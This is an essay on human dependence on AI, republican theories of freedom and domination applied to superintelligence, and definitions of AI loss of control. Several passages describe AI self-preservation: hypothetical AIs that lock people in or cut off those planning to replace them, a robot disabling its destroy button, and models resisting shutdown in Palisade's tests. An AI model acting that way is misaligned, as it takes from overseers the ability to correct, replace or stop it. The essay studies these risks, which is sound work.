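The most direct way to preserve skills is to keep using them. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper of the European Society for Organ Transplantation, recommends periodic "AI-off" practice for doctors. In the Norwegian trial, the AI raised the inexperienced doctors' detection rate by 7.6 percentage points. If they did one examination in ten without the AI, they would miss a polyp in fewer than one more patient in every hundred. That seems a small increase, although the patients affected might disagree.

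Practicing without the AI may not be enough to maintain people's skills. The Polish doctors did almost half of their examinations without the AI after it arrived, and their unassisted detection rate still seems to have fallen. If it fell because they looked less carefully, training them to search the whole screen might help more than adding days without the AI. Regular unassisted tests would at least show whether a remedy was working.

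Skills are also of little use without enough people and equipment. A hospital that wants to keep running if it loses its AI needs staff it can call on, records it can read without the AI, and a procedure it has rehearsed. It can limit the harm from a failure by keeping its data in a form other systems can use, so that it could switch to a supplier with a different underlying model.

All of this costs money, so a company that keeps spare staff will usually have higher costs than a competitor that doesn't, until the AI fails. This is a reason for regulators to require fallback capacity in essential services, because leaving the decision to each company would reward those that prepared least. The idea resembles Heitzig and Potham's suggested correction for a defunct robot, which gives weight to the time after the robot stops working.

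Not every skill that AI replaces is worth preserving. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues see no problem in losing skills that are truly obsolete, such as changing gears by hand in a world of automatic cars. The problem comes when people remain responsible for work they no longer understand. Their example is pilots, and they cite research linking skill erosion to crashes in which crews couldn't respond properly after automatic systems failed. In iTnews' *AI and skillsets*, Rinta-Kahila accepts that continued technological progress will make people reliant on technology, and says the question is which skills to keep.

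Most people depend on electricity far more than on any AI system, and few could manage for long without it. This dependence is reasonable because power cuts are usually short, engineers know how to end them, and hospitals and other essential services have generators. Depending on an AI system could also be reasonable if people knew roughly how long an outage might last, could get through it, and had someone who could restore or replace the service without the AI's help. A film recommendation system would easily meet these conditions, but one that ran a country's food distribution might not.

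The comparison with electricity doesn't cover an AI that stays on and works against people. Such an AI might cut people off because they plan to replace it, which a power station can't do. Hospital staff might cope for a week with the AI off, but be unable to get at the medicines if it were on and kept them locked up.

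## Whether a benevolent AI's unchecked power makes people unfree

An AI might be able to lock away a hospital's medicines but never do so, and staff might get whatever they asked for throughout their careers. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether people in that position are free, though the powerful party in their examples is usually a slave owner, a husband or an employer.

### The kindly master

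Republican political theory, named after the Roman republic rather than any modern party, treats freedom as the absence of a master. Its standard example is a slave whose kindly master lets them do whatever they like. Roman republicans still regarded this slave as unfree, because every choice depended on the master's goodwill. The philosopher Philip Pettit has done the most to revive this idea. His *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024) compares the slave to an employee whose employer can legally fire them at will.

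Republicans call this relationship *domination*. In a 1997 book, Pettit wrote that one party dominates another to the extent that it meets three conditions:

- It has the capacity to interfere.
- It can do so on an arbitrary basis.
- It can do so in choices that the other is in a position to make.

Interfering with a person's choice includes removing an option, attaching a penalty to it or misleading the person about it. The interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the powerful party to respect the person's interests as that person sees them.

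Pettit later replaced "arbitrary" with "uncontrolled". *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson 2017) illustrates the newer version with someone who gives a friend the key to their alcohol cabinet and asks the friend to return it only with 24 hours' notice. The friend interferes by making the owner wait, but doesn't dominate the owner, who set the terms. If the friend instead withheld the key out of concern for the owner's health, that would be domination despite the kind motive. Similarly, a car that refuses to drive to the pub dominates its owner if it acts on its own assessment of what is best, but not if it is following the owner's standing orders.

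Pettit's case for this view builds on an argument by Isaiah Berlin. If freedom only meant being able to do what you want, a prisoner could become free by learning to like prison. Berlin therefore held that every option has to be an open door, including those the person doesn't want. Pettit adds that open doors aren't enough if a doorkeeper can shut them at will. If they were enough, a slave could become free by flattering the master. For Pettit, people are free to choose among their options only if those options would stay open even if somebody else's wishes changed.

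To judge whether people are free, Pettit asks whether they are secure enough in their *basic liberties*, such as speech, movement and choice of work, to look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. People can meet this standard without complete protection from one another.

### Being powerful and being lucky

In 1980, the political theorist Brian Barry asked whether it is better to be powerful or lucky. Barry divided a person's chance of getting what they want into two parts:

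success = luck + decisiveness.

A person's luck is the chance that they would get what they want without trying, and their decisiveness is how much trying adds to that chance. Suppose two passengers both want to go to the station. The first is in a car that always drives there, whatever anyone says, so has a luck of 1 and a decisiveness of 0. The second is in a car that stays put until the passenger tells it where to go, so has a luck of 0 and a decisiveness of 1. Both reach the station, but only the second could have chosen another destination.

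Empowerment already measures this difference, since the first passenger has 0 bits and the second, who can choose among eight places, has 3. But the second car follows instructions only because its AI is disposed to, so its passenger is lucky to have this power and would lose it if that disposition changed. Republicans object to this further dependence. To *secure* an outcome in their sense, a person must be able to get it even if the AI becomes disposed to do something else.

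### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's theory to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every field. The paper starts from a 1970 remark by the computer scientist Marvin Minsky that computers might, if people were lucky, keep them as pets. Many researchers responded to such worries by trying to ensure that AI would be friendly. Sparrow argues that friendliness would leave the main problem unsolved:

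1. One agent dominates another if it can interfere at will in the other's choices, whether or not it ever does.
2. A superintelligent AI could interfere in people's choices, and they could not stop it.
3. Making the AI friendly changes what it wants to do but not what it is able to do.
4. So even a friendly superintelligence would dominate people.
5. People are not free if something dominates them.
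6. So even a friendly superintelligence would make people unfree.

Sparrow concludes that anyone who thinks research might produce a superintelligence has a strong reason to stop that research. The second premise comes from the people Sparrow is criticizing, who want a superintelligence to be friendly because they doubt that anyone could restrain it.

Sparrow argues that a government's power is compatible with freedom only if citizens can challenge its decisions and, in the last resort, overthrow it. Since people couldn't overthrow a superintelligence, Sparrow concludes that they would be unfree even if it were friendly and, like a government department, asked them what they wanted and then carried it out.

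Another reply is that designers might build an AI that would never want to act against people. Sparrow admits that this case tests the limits of ordinary ideas about freedom, but argues that people would still be unfree because the AI *could* harm them if it wanted to. People would be free only if the AI were unable to act against their interests, presumably because its design made it impossible for it to want to. Sparrow doubts that people could impose this limit on a superintelligence, and questions whether a machine with such a limit would count as an agent. If the AI's motives could not change, any mistake in them would also be permanent.

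Another objection is that an AI can't dominate anyone because it has no will. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, attributes this view to Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, who argue that rule by algorithm could reduce domination by taking decisions away from biased or moody officials. They accept that an algorithm might still impose its creators' will. If a bank uses one to decide who gets a loan, for example, customers need a way to challenge the result.

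The objection works better for a fixed scoring formula than for an AI that makes plans. In Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026), an agent is a system that can reliably achieve a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representation of its surroundings. Pettit uses this definition to explain how councils and teams of lifeguards can dominate people. Many AI systems also seem to meet the definition. If they do, Sparrow's argument doesn't depend on whether AI is conscious.

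### Luck's reply

In *Freedom, AI and God*, Morgan Luck (2024) accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people but questions whether that would be bad. Luck points out that almost nobody would board a plane if the best possible outcome was a hijacking that everyone survived. Similarly, if being an AI's pet is a bad outcome and also the best that people can hope for, they shouldn't build the AI, however likely that outcome is.

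Luck then replaces the AI with God. The philosopher Richard Swinburne describes God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, and therefore perfectly good. Such a God could interfere in people's lives without their permission, and nobody could remove God from power or meet God as an equal, so Sparrow's reasoning implies that people should also want God not to exist. Anyone who finds that hard to accept has to reject one of the premises, and Luck rejects the assumption that people should want to be as free as possible.

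Luck supports this by imagining two futures. In both, a friendly AI gives people technologies that make them decadent and fearful, and they decide to attack every alien civilization that might threaten their luxury. In the first future, the AI can't act against human interests, and humanity destroys or enslaves all other sentient life. In the second, the AI can act against those interests when appropriate, and it stops the attack. Luck considers the second future better, even though its AI dominates humanity, and concludes that people should want *optimal freedom*, meaning as much freedom as they can have while something remains able to interfere for the right reasons.

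The story is persuasive about the attack but doesn't justify such broad power. A republican would also object to humanity's unchecked power over the aliens. They would want a check on humanity that was accountable to those it affected, much as police officers stop violent people under laws that citizens can change, but Luck's AI is accountable to nobody. An AI could also be able to stop a fleet of warships without being able to decide who may leave their car.

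Luck's other example is parents, who dominate their children. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents should be able to do this, because children need care and intimacy that would otherwise be impossible, but that they should do it as little as they can. Courts can intervene when parents abuse their power, and children eventually outgrow it. A superintelligence's power might have neither limit, and Luck acknowledges that what justifies power over children may not justify power over adults.

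The comparison with God also leaves out how people would know that the AI was good. Swinburne's God is good by definition, whereas an AI's goodness would depend on whether its designers had succeeded, and if they hadn't, people couldn't correct it. Luck isn't confident that a real superintelligence would be the right kind of agent. Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets. The remaining disagreement is about how much a loss of freedom matters when the one who holds the power really is good. Sparrow shows that there would be a loss, but not that it would outweigh every benefit, such as an end to most disease.

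### Power that nobody is likely to use

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reject the republican definition of freedom. They hold that other people's power makes someone less free only to the extent that those people are likely to use it. In *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, Carter (2008) stresses that they dispute what freedom means, not whether republican policies are good.

Their view is more sensitive to unused power than it may seem. Carter and Shnayderman (2018), in *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"*, explain that a person's freedom on this view depends on how likely interference would be if they tried each action, including actions they never try. It also depends on which options they could take in combination. Slaves who avoid punishment by flattering their master are less free because they can't both stop flattering and keep their other options.

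Suppose one of the AI car's eight destinations is a workshop that could replace the AI, and the AI takes passengers there if they ask but then refuses to drive them anywhere again. A passenger can choose any of the eight places on the first trip, but over ten trips can complete only about 30% of the itineraries that would be possible if the AI always cooperated. In Carter and Kramer's sense, even a passenger who never asked to go to the workshop would be less free.

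Republicans say that a slave whose master is almost certain never to interfere is unfree, while Carter and Kramer say that the slave has considerable freedom. Pettit's answer, as Goldwater describes it, is that slavery and unfreedom are connected by definition. On this view, someone either has the status of a free person or lacks it, regardless of the odds of interference.

Carter and Shnayderman call the case "mind-bogglingly unrealistic". For a slave to be almost as free as anyone else, the master would have to be extremely unlikely to interfere whatever the slave did, to sell the slave, or to die without arranging for the slave's release. The master would also need a reason not to free the slave. This is a fair reply about human slave owners, but AI developers are trying to create something close to that case. They want an AI that is extremely unlikely to turn against people, that thieves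 can't steal and retrain, and whose successors will be as trustworthy as it is. If they succeeded, the disagreement would apply to a real system.

The two sides often recommend the same policies. Kramer observes that the best way to make oppression unlikely is usually to stop anyone from accumulating the power to oppress. The same reasoning supports limits on what an AI can do, unless people become so confident in its motives that further limits would hardly make oppression less likely.

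### Whether anyone could be free

If the mere possibility of interference makes people unfree, perhaps nobody is free. Christian List and Laura Valentini defend *freedom as independence*, which requires the absence of constraints in the actual world and in a range of similar possible ones. They drop the republican condition that interference must be arbitrary to make someone unfree. Carter and Shnayderman reply with the example of Mark, an ordinary man whose wife could stab him while he sleeps but almost certainly never will. They argue that if a slave is unfree even though his kindly master will never interfere with him, then Mark is unfree too.

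List and Valentini might try to count only interference that the law permits. But that would make Mark unfree to use the bathroom, since the law allows his wife to get there first. Pettit can say that Mark's wife doesn't dominate him, because the law would punish her for stabbing him. Carter and Shnayderman answer that some group could always take over the state and escape punishment, so nobody would be free even on Pettit's view.

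Simpson raises the same problem with groups. Suppose three kind masters could overpower a slave, but only if at least two of them worked together. Simpson argues that the slave is still unfree, because the masters leave the slave alone only by choice, and the slave would still be wise to keep them happy. But any group of neighbours could combine against anyone in the same way, so the same reasoning would make everyone unfree. Republicans can't deny that such groups have power, because their theory relies on citizens' ability to join together against a government that ignores them. Lovett and Pettit, in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, reply directly to this charge that the theory defeats itself.

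Pettit answers by distinguishing an existing agent that can interfere from one that might come to exist. Three strangers who could together overpower someone, but don't know that the others would help, pose a risk but do not yet dominate anyone. Hostile racists in a café do dominate a customer they despise if each knows that the others would back them up. The distinction is reasonable for people, who need time and trust to combine. It is less reassuring for AI systems that can communicate instantly or are copies of one model, since each may already be able to predict what the others would do.

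Niko Kolodny, who has raised similar objections, thinks republicans have misidentified what is wrong with slavery. As Pettit reports the argument, people have a claim against being ranked below another person, and this *subordination* can occur only between human individuals. It is less objectionable when brief, limited in scope or easy to escape. An AI therefore couldn't subordinate anyone, but the people who controlled it could, so it would matter who owned the car's AI and whether passengers could easily take another car. The argument is important for AI systems that obey someone, but it doesn't help with a superintelligence that nobody controls, since that would leave everyone equally powerless.

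Another lesson, according to Simpson, is that freedom always depends partly on other people's virtue. If so, relying on an AI's good character wouldn't by itself make people unfree. But when people rely on one another, several usually have to turn against someone before that person is in serious danger, and others may come to help. If a single AI could overpower everybody, a change in that one system would be enough to put everyone in serious danger.

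### What each view would measure

On Carter and Kramer's view, an analyst measuring freedom should weight each thing the AI might do by its probability, which gives an expected figure. The republican view calls for a worst-case figure instead, based on what people could still do if the AI's will changed.

Republicans also have a way to decide which behaviours the worst case should include. Simpson describes a test that Kolodny suggested on their behalf, without endorsing it. The test is whether one agent would succeed in interfering with another if it decided to, with everything else kept as fixed as possible, including what everyone else wants. For the car, the worst case would include whatever its AI could do with its present abilities, but not a hostile crowd blocking the road, unless a crowd already wanted to block it.

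Suppose the car's AI locks the door on one trip in a million. The first row uses the score that rewards reliability, and the other two rows use the number of places a passenger can be sure of reaching.

| What the figure allows for | Without the release handle | With the handle |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's probable behaviour (Carter and Kramer) | Almost 3 bits | Almost 3 bits |
| Any change in the AI's will (republicans) | 0 bits | 1 bit |
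| Any change in anyone's will (List and Valentini, as their critics read them) | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The last row is of little use because it would be zero for every car. Someone outside could always hold the door shut.

A republican measure of freedom can also miss differences that matter. Carter and Shnayderman compare the effect of the Patriot Act, an American security law, on two people: a white Christian insurance worker in rural South Dakota and a devout Muslim student from Pakistan who is studying nuclear physics. The state has the same powers over both but is much more likely to use them against the student. Likewise, an AI that might act against anyone who tried to replace it would threaten engineers more than other people, and only a measure that included probabilities would capture this difference.

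Kolodny's test has a weakness when the agent is a capable AI. Pettit holds that agents can't exercise a power they don't know they have, so an AI that has never noticed how to jam the handle wouldn't yet dominate the passenger in that way. That makes sense for a person, who may never think of it, but an AI might work it out within seconds of wanting to, or write the software it was missing. The list should therefore include both what the AI can do now and whatever it could learn or acquire in the time available.

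Pettit would probably not reduce domination to a single figure. It can vary in how long the power lasts, how severe the interference could be and how much the powerful party would lose by interfering, among other ways. Pettit avoids having to combine these by asking whether people have adequate protection in their basic liberties. For an AI, that would mean checking separately whether people could still speak, travel, change jobs and get medical care if it turned against them. Under this test, even an AI that controlled every film recommendation would be of little concern for that reason.

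A passenger deciding whether to take a trip tonight can reasonably rely on the expected figure. The republican figure is more useful to a society deciding whether to give an AI a power that the society couldn't take back, because the decision would have to remain good even if the AI changed in ways nobody can predict.

### "Will not" and "cannot"

If an AI were certain never to interfere, the expected figure would be the same whether it was unwilling or unable to. Republicans usually insist that the difference matters. Simpson quotes Pettit as arguing that even someone who believes interference is wrong might still interfere, out of weakness or malice, so only an outside check can end that person's domination of others. But Pettit has allowed an exception for an internal limit that disables someone as a phobia does, so a master whose phobia made interference impossible wouldn't dominate a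 slave in the relevant choices.

Sparrow's machine that could never want to harm people might fit this exception. Sparrow questions whether such a machine would still be an agent, but Luck points out that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and they are still agents. If an AI were just as incapable of wanting to do something, it would be hard to explain why it matters that the AI could do it "if it wanted to".

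With software, though, developers routinely change a model's goals by retraining it, and a thief could do the same. The table compares four cars, none of which has ever locked anyone in.

| Why the AI doesn't lock people in | What would have to change | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| It chooses not to | Its decision | The AI, at any moment |
| Training has made it unable to want to | The model's parameters | The developer, a thief, or an AI with access to its own training |
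| It has no access to the lock | Its permissions | Whoever manages the software, or an AI that can break in |
| The car has a mechanical release | The hardware | Someone with tools |

"Will not" therefore gradually becomes "cannot" as the changes needed for interference get harder to make and fewer people, or no AI, can make them. The second car might be safer than the third if its developer guarded the model well and the lock's software was badly protected. But the developer would then have power over the passenger, who would need some control over the developer to be free in the republican sense.

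An inability would protect people from an AI that went wrong, but as Luck's story shows, it could also prevent a good AI from stopping a terrible act. And an AI that could want only what its designers had chosen would keep pursuing any goals they had chosen by mistake. A release handle avoids both problems because it doesn't change the AI's motives and removes only its power to keep someone in the car.

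The four cars would have identical safety records, so to tell them apart, someone would have to inspect the door and find out who can change the AI.

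## Judging whether humanity keeps power

Judging whether humanity keeps power is harder than judging whether one passenger does, because some people can gain power by taking it from others, and nobody can switch off every AI system for a month to see how the world copes. Governments and researchers have instead tried to define *loss of control*, so that developers know what to look for before it happens.

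Suppose an AI system does whatever people ask, and would shut down or accept changes if asked, but is so capable that nobody could stop it if it refused. People would then have a great deal of conditional power but almost no robust control. Some of these definitions count this as a loss of control, others don't, and for several the answer depends on how one reads a single word.

### When control counts as lost

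*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes the definition of loss-of-control risk in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The definition covers risks "from humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". People with the cooperative AI still have this ability if "reliably" means that it has worked every time so far. If it also has to work when the AI resists, they lost it when the system became too capable to stop. Because the Code defines a risk, not an event, a developer might have to assess such a system before it had refused anything.

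On either reading, the Code's definition covers only control of the model, so a hospital that could shut its AI down but couldn't then treat anyone would not count as having lost control.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control" when regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". A cooperative AI that nobody could stop by force meets only the second half of this definition, because it still does as people ask. It would meet both halves at its first serious refusal, so people relying on this definition would recognize the loss only when it was too late to prevent. The report also lists three requirements for such a loss: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives the system an opportunity. This AI may lack only the propensity.

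The 2025 edition required "no clear path to regaining control". The newer wording also covers cases where people could regain control, but only through an extreme sacrifice, such as shutting down a country's hospitals. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its emergency planning on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible". According to the paper, a loss that people can't reverse would last indefinitely but wouldn't always be a catastrophe.

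The 2026 report's discussion of loss of control covers *active* loss, in which AI systems undermine oversight. A footnote distinguishes this from *passive* loss, in which people rely on AI so heavily that their control weakens. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes both in its main definition. Passive loss comes closer to the test case because it can happen even with a fully cooperative AI. But how much people rely on an AI doesn't determine whether they can stop it, since they could hand every decision to one they could easily stop or be unable to stop one they hardly use.

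Uuk and colleagues take the developer's point of view and consider control lost when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. They hold that a perfectly aligned system will remain controllable, but also that fully delegating decisions to AI would be a loss of control. An AI that acted on what it believed people would approve of, without waiting for instructions, could be a perfectly aligned system to which people had fully delegated decisions. The two claims are consistent if the AI would hand the decisions back when asked, but people's control would then depend on its willingness to do so.

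Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* summarizes a taxonomy that runs from *deviation* through *bounded* to *strict* loss of control. The taxonomy grades cases by how much harm they do and how hard that harm is to stop, so an AI that has harmed nobody barely counts as a loss of control. The same work analyses how society could enter a "state of vulnerability" to loss of control, a term that fits the cooperative but unstoppable AI much better.

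### Getting what people want

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, argue that what matters is whether people can do what they want, which needn't involve controlling AI. They define control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Having resources is therefore not enough, since a farmer with a great harvest who can't cook will still go hungry. On this view, people can also lose control without an AI gaining any, for example if it swamps the courts with fake evidence.

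People with the cooperative AI set goals and achieve them, so they seem to be in control. But Chin and colleagues let whoever sets the goal decide what "reliably" means, and give the example of equipment that has to work 95% of the time. By that standard, a passenger would be in control of a car that locked them in on one trip in a hundred. Chin and colleagues also require *requisite variety*, meaning enough capacity to deal with whatever might get in the way. If an AI's refusal is one of those things, people who couldn't overcome it lack that capacity even if the AI never refuses.

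Under the condition about foregone conclusions, what Barry called luck doesn't count as control. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does. Likewise, if an AI arranged good lives for people regardless of their choices, they wouldn't control whether their lives went well.

*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes three ways people could lose power to AI. People are *dominated* when they are subject to illegitimate power, whether or not it is used, much as in Pettit's theory. They are *incapacitated* when they lose the capacity to build a good life, and *disenfranchised* when they lose influence over how civilization develops. The cooperative AI therefore dominates people unless something makes its power legitimate, but it doesn't incapacitate them. Whether it disenfranchises them depends on how much it leaves them to decide.

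Bales imagines a future in which humanity keeps most of Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilization across the rest of the Milky Way. People could live well and govern themselves but would have no say in most of what happened. Bales doesn't settle whether this would count as disempowerment, because the answer depends partly on how undesirable this future would be. People might be able to do almost as much as they can now, since few of their present options lie beyond Earth, but they would hold only a tiny share of the galaxy's power.

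### Four arrangements

The table compares what people could do under four arrangements. "Gone" means the AI is off or absent, and "opposed" means it is running and working against people.

| Arrangement | AI cooperates | AI gone | AI opposed | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient superintelligence with no outside check | Its owners can do almost anything; others can do what the owners allow | Whatever people can still do for themselves, perhaps little | Nothing that the AI wants to prevent | Whether it stays obedient, and to whom |
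| Benevolent AI guardian that consults people | A great deal, except what it judges harmful | Perhaps little, and people can't remove it without its consent | Nothing that the AI wants to prevent | Whether it is and stays good, and whether it keeps people capable |
| Several AI systems that check one another | A great deal | Most of it if one system goes, perhaps little if all do | A lot if the other systems side with people, nothing if all turn against them | Whether the systems would fail separately |
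| Capable AI that people can switch off and do without | A great deal, though perhaps less than with the others | Enough to run essential services | The same as when it is gone, if the switch works | Whether the switch works against this AI, and whether people keep their skills |

The owners of the obedient superintelligence can direct, modify and shut it down for as long as it obeys. The developer would pass a test of its control even if everyone else had lost all influence. Chin and colleagues argue that any claim about control has to state who has it and at what level, and "humanity keeps control" can be true of only a few people.

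The guardian could give ordinary people more influence than many governments do. It might hold votes and always follow the results, but the votes would matter only as long as it chose to follow them. A guardian that valued people's freedom could teach them to manage without it and help them build a switch it couldn't block, which would turn the second arrangement into the fourth. Refusing to help would be grounds for suspicion, although the guardian might honestly believe that people would misuse the switch.

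Having several AI systems should make it harder for any one of them to take over. Bales suggests that people could form alliances with some systems against others, and that systems that cared about people might build institutions to restrain the rest. Even a selfish AI might prefer to trade with people, because using force would invite retaliation.

But trade may protect people less when there are many AI systems. Bales cites economic research finding that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, while trade with many partners can make war more likely because each country depends less on any one partner. An AI that could trade with other AI systems might have less reason to avoid conflict with people. People also need something to offer or threaten in order to bargain, and that may not last as AI improves.

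The other weakness is that the systems may fail together. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that by late 2025 three companies held 88% of the market for selling businesses access to language models. Models with similar designs and training data can share blind spots. Chin and colleagues suggest obligations that grow with a company's importance, like those for the world's largest banks. Regulators sort those banks into five levels, require bigger financial buffers at higher levels, and keep the top level empty to discourage any bank from growing into it. Instead of holding a bigger buffer, an AI company might have to prove that its customers could carry on without it.

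The fourth arrangement looks best partly because its description assumes that people can switch off the AI and do without it, which they can't in the others. That assumption may be wrong, and the AI may become harder to stop as it improves. If it does, the fourth arrangement turns into the first or the second, possibly without anyone noticing.

### Whether anyone has ever had robust control

Perhaps robust control is too much to ask, because no ruler has ever had it. The philosopher David Hume argued in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741) that the governed are always stronger than their governors, who therefore rely on opinion. A Roman emperor could force unarmed subjects to obey him, but only if his guards were willing to follow him.

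Two centuries earlier, the French judge Étienne de La Boétie made a similar argument in the *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*. He argued that a tyrant has only the power that people lend, so if they stopped serving, the tyrant would fall without a fight, like a statue whose base has been removed. La Boétie also described how the service is organized: half a dozen people have direct access to the tyrant, six hundred profit under them, and six thousand profit under the six hundred.

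Democracies depend on cooperation too. Voters can't remove a president if the clerks won't count the votes, the courts won't enforce the result and the army won't act. If the worst case includes everyone else refusing to cooperate, no government or electorate has ever had any power, yet people reasonably say that some of them were in charge. The objection is that if power that depends on soldiers and officials is good enough, power that depends on a well-behaved AI should be too. An AI might even be more dependable than soldiers, who can be bribed or frightened.

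The answer depends partly on whose power is at stake. When soldiers refuse to obey a ruler, the ruler loses power but humanity doesn't, because the soldiers are part of humanity. In coalition logic, a group's own members aren't among the opponents it has to overcome. If an AI refuses to cooperate and nobody can do without it, humanity as a whole loses power.

Humanity might be able to shut down every data centre if everyone cooperated, but people often fail to act together. That ability is of little use if the few engineers who know how to do it work for someone who objects. A realistic test would assume that both the AI and a fair number of people refuse to help.

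Another reply is that human cooperation depends on many people who can each refuse separately, while copies of one AI may all act alike. Suppose a government needs at least half of its 100 officials to carry out an order, and each refuses one time in ten. If they decide independently, the chance that more than half refuse is less than one in a trillion trillion. If all 100 are copies of an AI that always make the same choice, the chance that they all refuse is one in ten.

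Real officials influence one another and react to the same events. Suppose that on one day in a hundred, a massacre or a lost war makes each official 60% likely to refuse. The chance that more than half refuse on any given day then rises to about 1 in 100. Most of the protection in the first calculation therefore came from the officials' independence, and having many officials helps much less without it.

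Copies of an AI don't always act alike. In Palisade's shutdown tests, the same model given the same instructions resisted in some trials and complied in others. But this variation doesn't give people a loyal group of copies to turn to, and a single faulty update could change every copy at once, whereas no single event can retrain all of a country's officials overnight.

People who refuse an order also have to live with the result. Soldiers have families who need food and medical care, so they have reasons to keep a society running even while they disobey its government. An AI may have no such reasons. When people refuse together, they often do so over a grievance that others can see and share, such as unpaid wages or an order to shoot a crowd, which is why La Boétie could recommend refusal as a cure for tyranny. An AI might refuse because of a flaw in its training that nobody noticed.

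These replies show that depending on many people usually differs from depending on one AI. They don't show that human institutions are safe to depend on, since armies have overthrown many governments and officials have carried out terrible orders almost unanimously. The objection is right that control can't mean being able to act regardless of what everyone else does. A fairer standard is whether people could still act if any one AI system, or all the systems likely to fail with it, turned against them while most people kept cooperating.

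### The cost of insisting on it

Keeping robust control could mean giving up help that people badly want. If people forgo a more capable AI that could cure a disease ten years sooner, the patients who die in those ten years lose their lives for everyone else's security, and they might reasonably have preferred the cure.

Whether a guardian's benefits outweigh its risks depends on how far ahead people look. Suppose a guardian provides 100 units of benefit a year, but each year there is some chance that it turns against people and they get nothing from then on. A more limited AI that people can switch off provides 60 units a year without this risk. Over ten years, the guardian provides more expected benefit if the risk is below about 12% a year. Over a hundred years the threshold falls to about 1.1%, and over a thousand years to about 0.11%. A patient who needs help this year might therefore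 accept a danger that someone thinking about future generations would refuse, even if they agreed about the risk.

Some precautions are much less demanding. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. According to *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026), the delay was mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. These measures should make the AI more likely to cooperate and harder to steal, but they don't prepare people to manage without it.

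Much of the help people want from an AI would outlast it. If an AI discovers a drug, the drug still works after someone switches the AI off, as long as people can manufacture it. The conflict between getting help and keeping control is greater when the AI runs something, such as a power grid or a food supply, because people then need it every day. It makes sense to insist on robust control over those AIs first, and to be more relaxed about an AI that gives answers people can check and keep.

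People might still vote to hand everything to an AI guardian. That would be a use of their power, but it would bind later generations who had no vote. If people instead handed over one task at a time, and kept the staff and equipment needed to take it back, they could change their minds. This would be slower and more expensive, and some of the benefits would be permanently lost if the guardian turned out to be trustworthy.

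### What promises of human control leave open

OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's announcement. It begins with the belief that AI should "maximize human empowerment" and ensure that people stay in control. These aims can conflict. For example, Heitzig and Potham's robot usually disables its destroy button because doing so increases human power as the robot measures it.

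Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their warning that even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond human understanding. Their warning conflicts with the view of Uuk and colleagues and is closer to Sparrow's view that friendliness isn't enough. It suggests that their promise to preserve human control rules out a benevolent guardian. But if "control" only requires that the AI carry out people's wishes, a company could believe it had kept that promise after building a guardian that followed every vote.

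The statement proposes that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed people, and show that they have sufficient safeguards before each step up. According to Landymore, Altman said the limits could rise as human capabilities and confidence in safety measures grow. Downes (2026), in a commentary that shares the statement's title, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems about right if each company decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough, but too harsh if independent judges decide.

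The statement refers to *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a standard for tracking progress. A limit on perplexity might keep an AI from becoming unstoppable, but perplexity doesn't measure what people can do without the AI. Two countries could use the same model, and only the one with trained staff and working backups could safely switch it off. The phrase "human capabilities" raises the same problem, because if it includes what people can do with an AI's help, each better model could justify raising the limit for the next.

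China's promise is shorter. After Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The word "always" makes the promise stronger, but "human" leaves it weak, because an AI that obeyed a single ruler would be under human control. The promise also includes no standard for what the control has to withstand. An AI that nobody could stop might obey people for years, and both governments would seem to be keeping the promise until it refused.

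A promise that humans will keep power would be easier to check if it named who could stop the AI, what the AI might do to prevent them, and how long people could manage without it. For example, a government could promise that its regulator could cut off any company's models within an hour, even if the company and the models resisted, and that hospitals and food suppliers could then run for three months without them. Inspectors could test the second part by switching the models off for a while. The first part would be much harder to test, because a drill with a cooperative AI wouldn't show whether the regulator could stop one that resisted.
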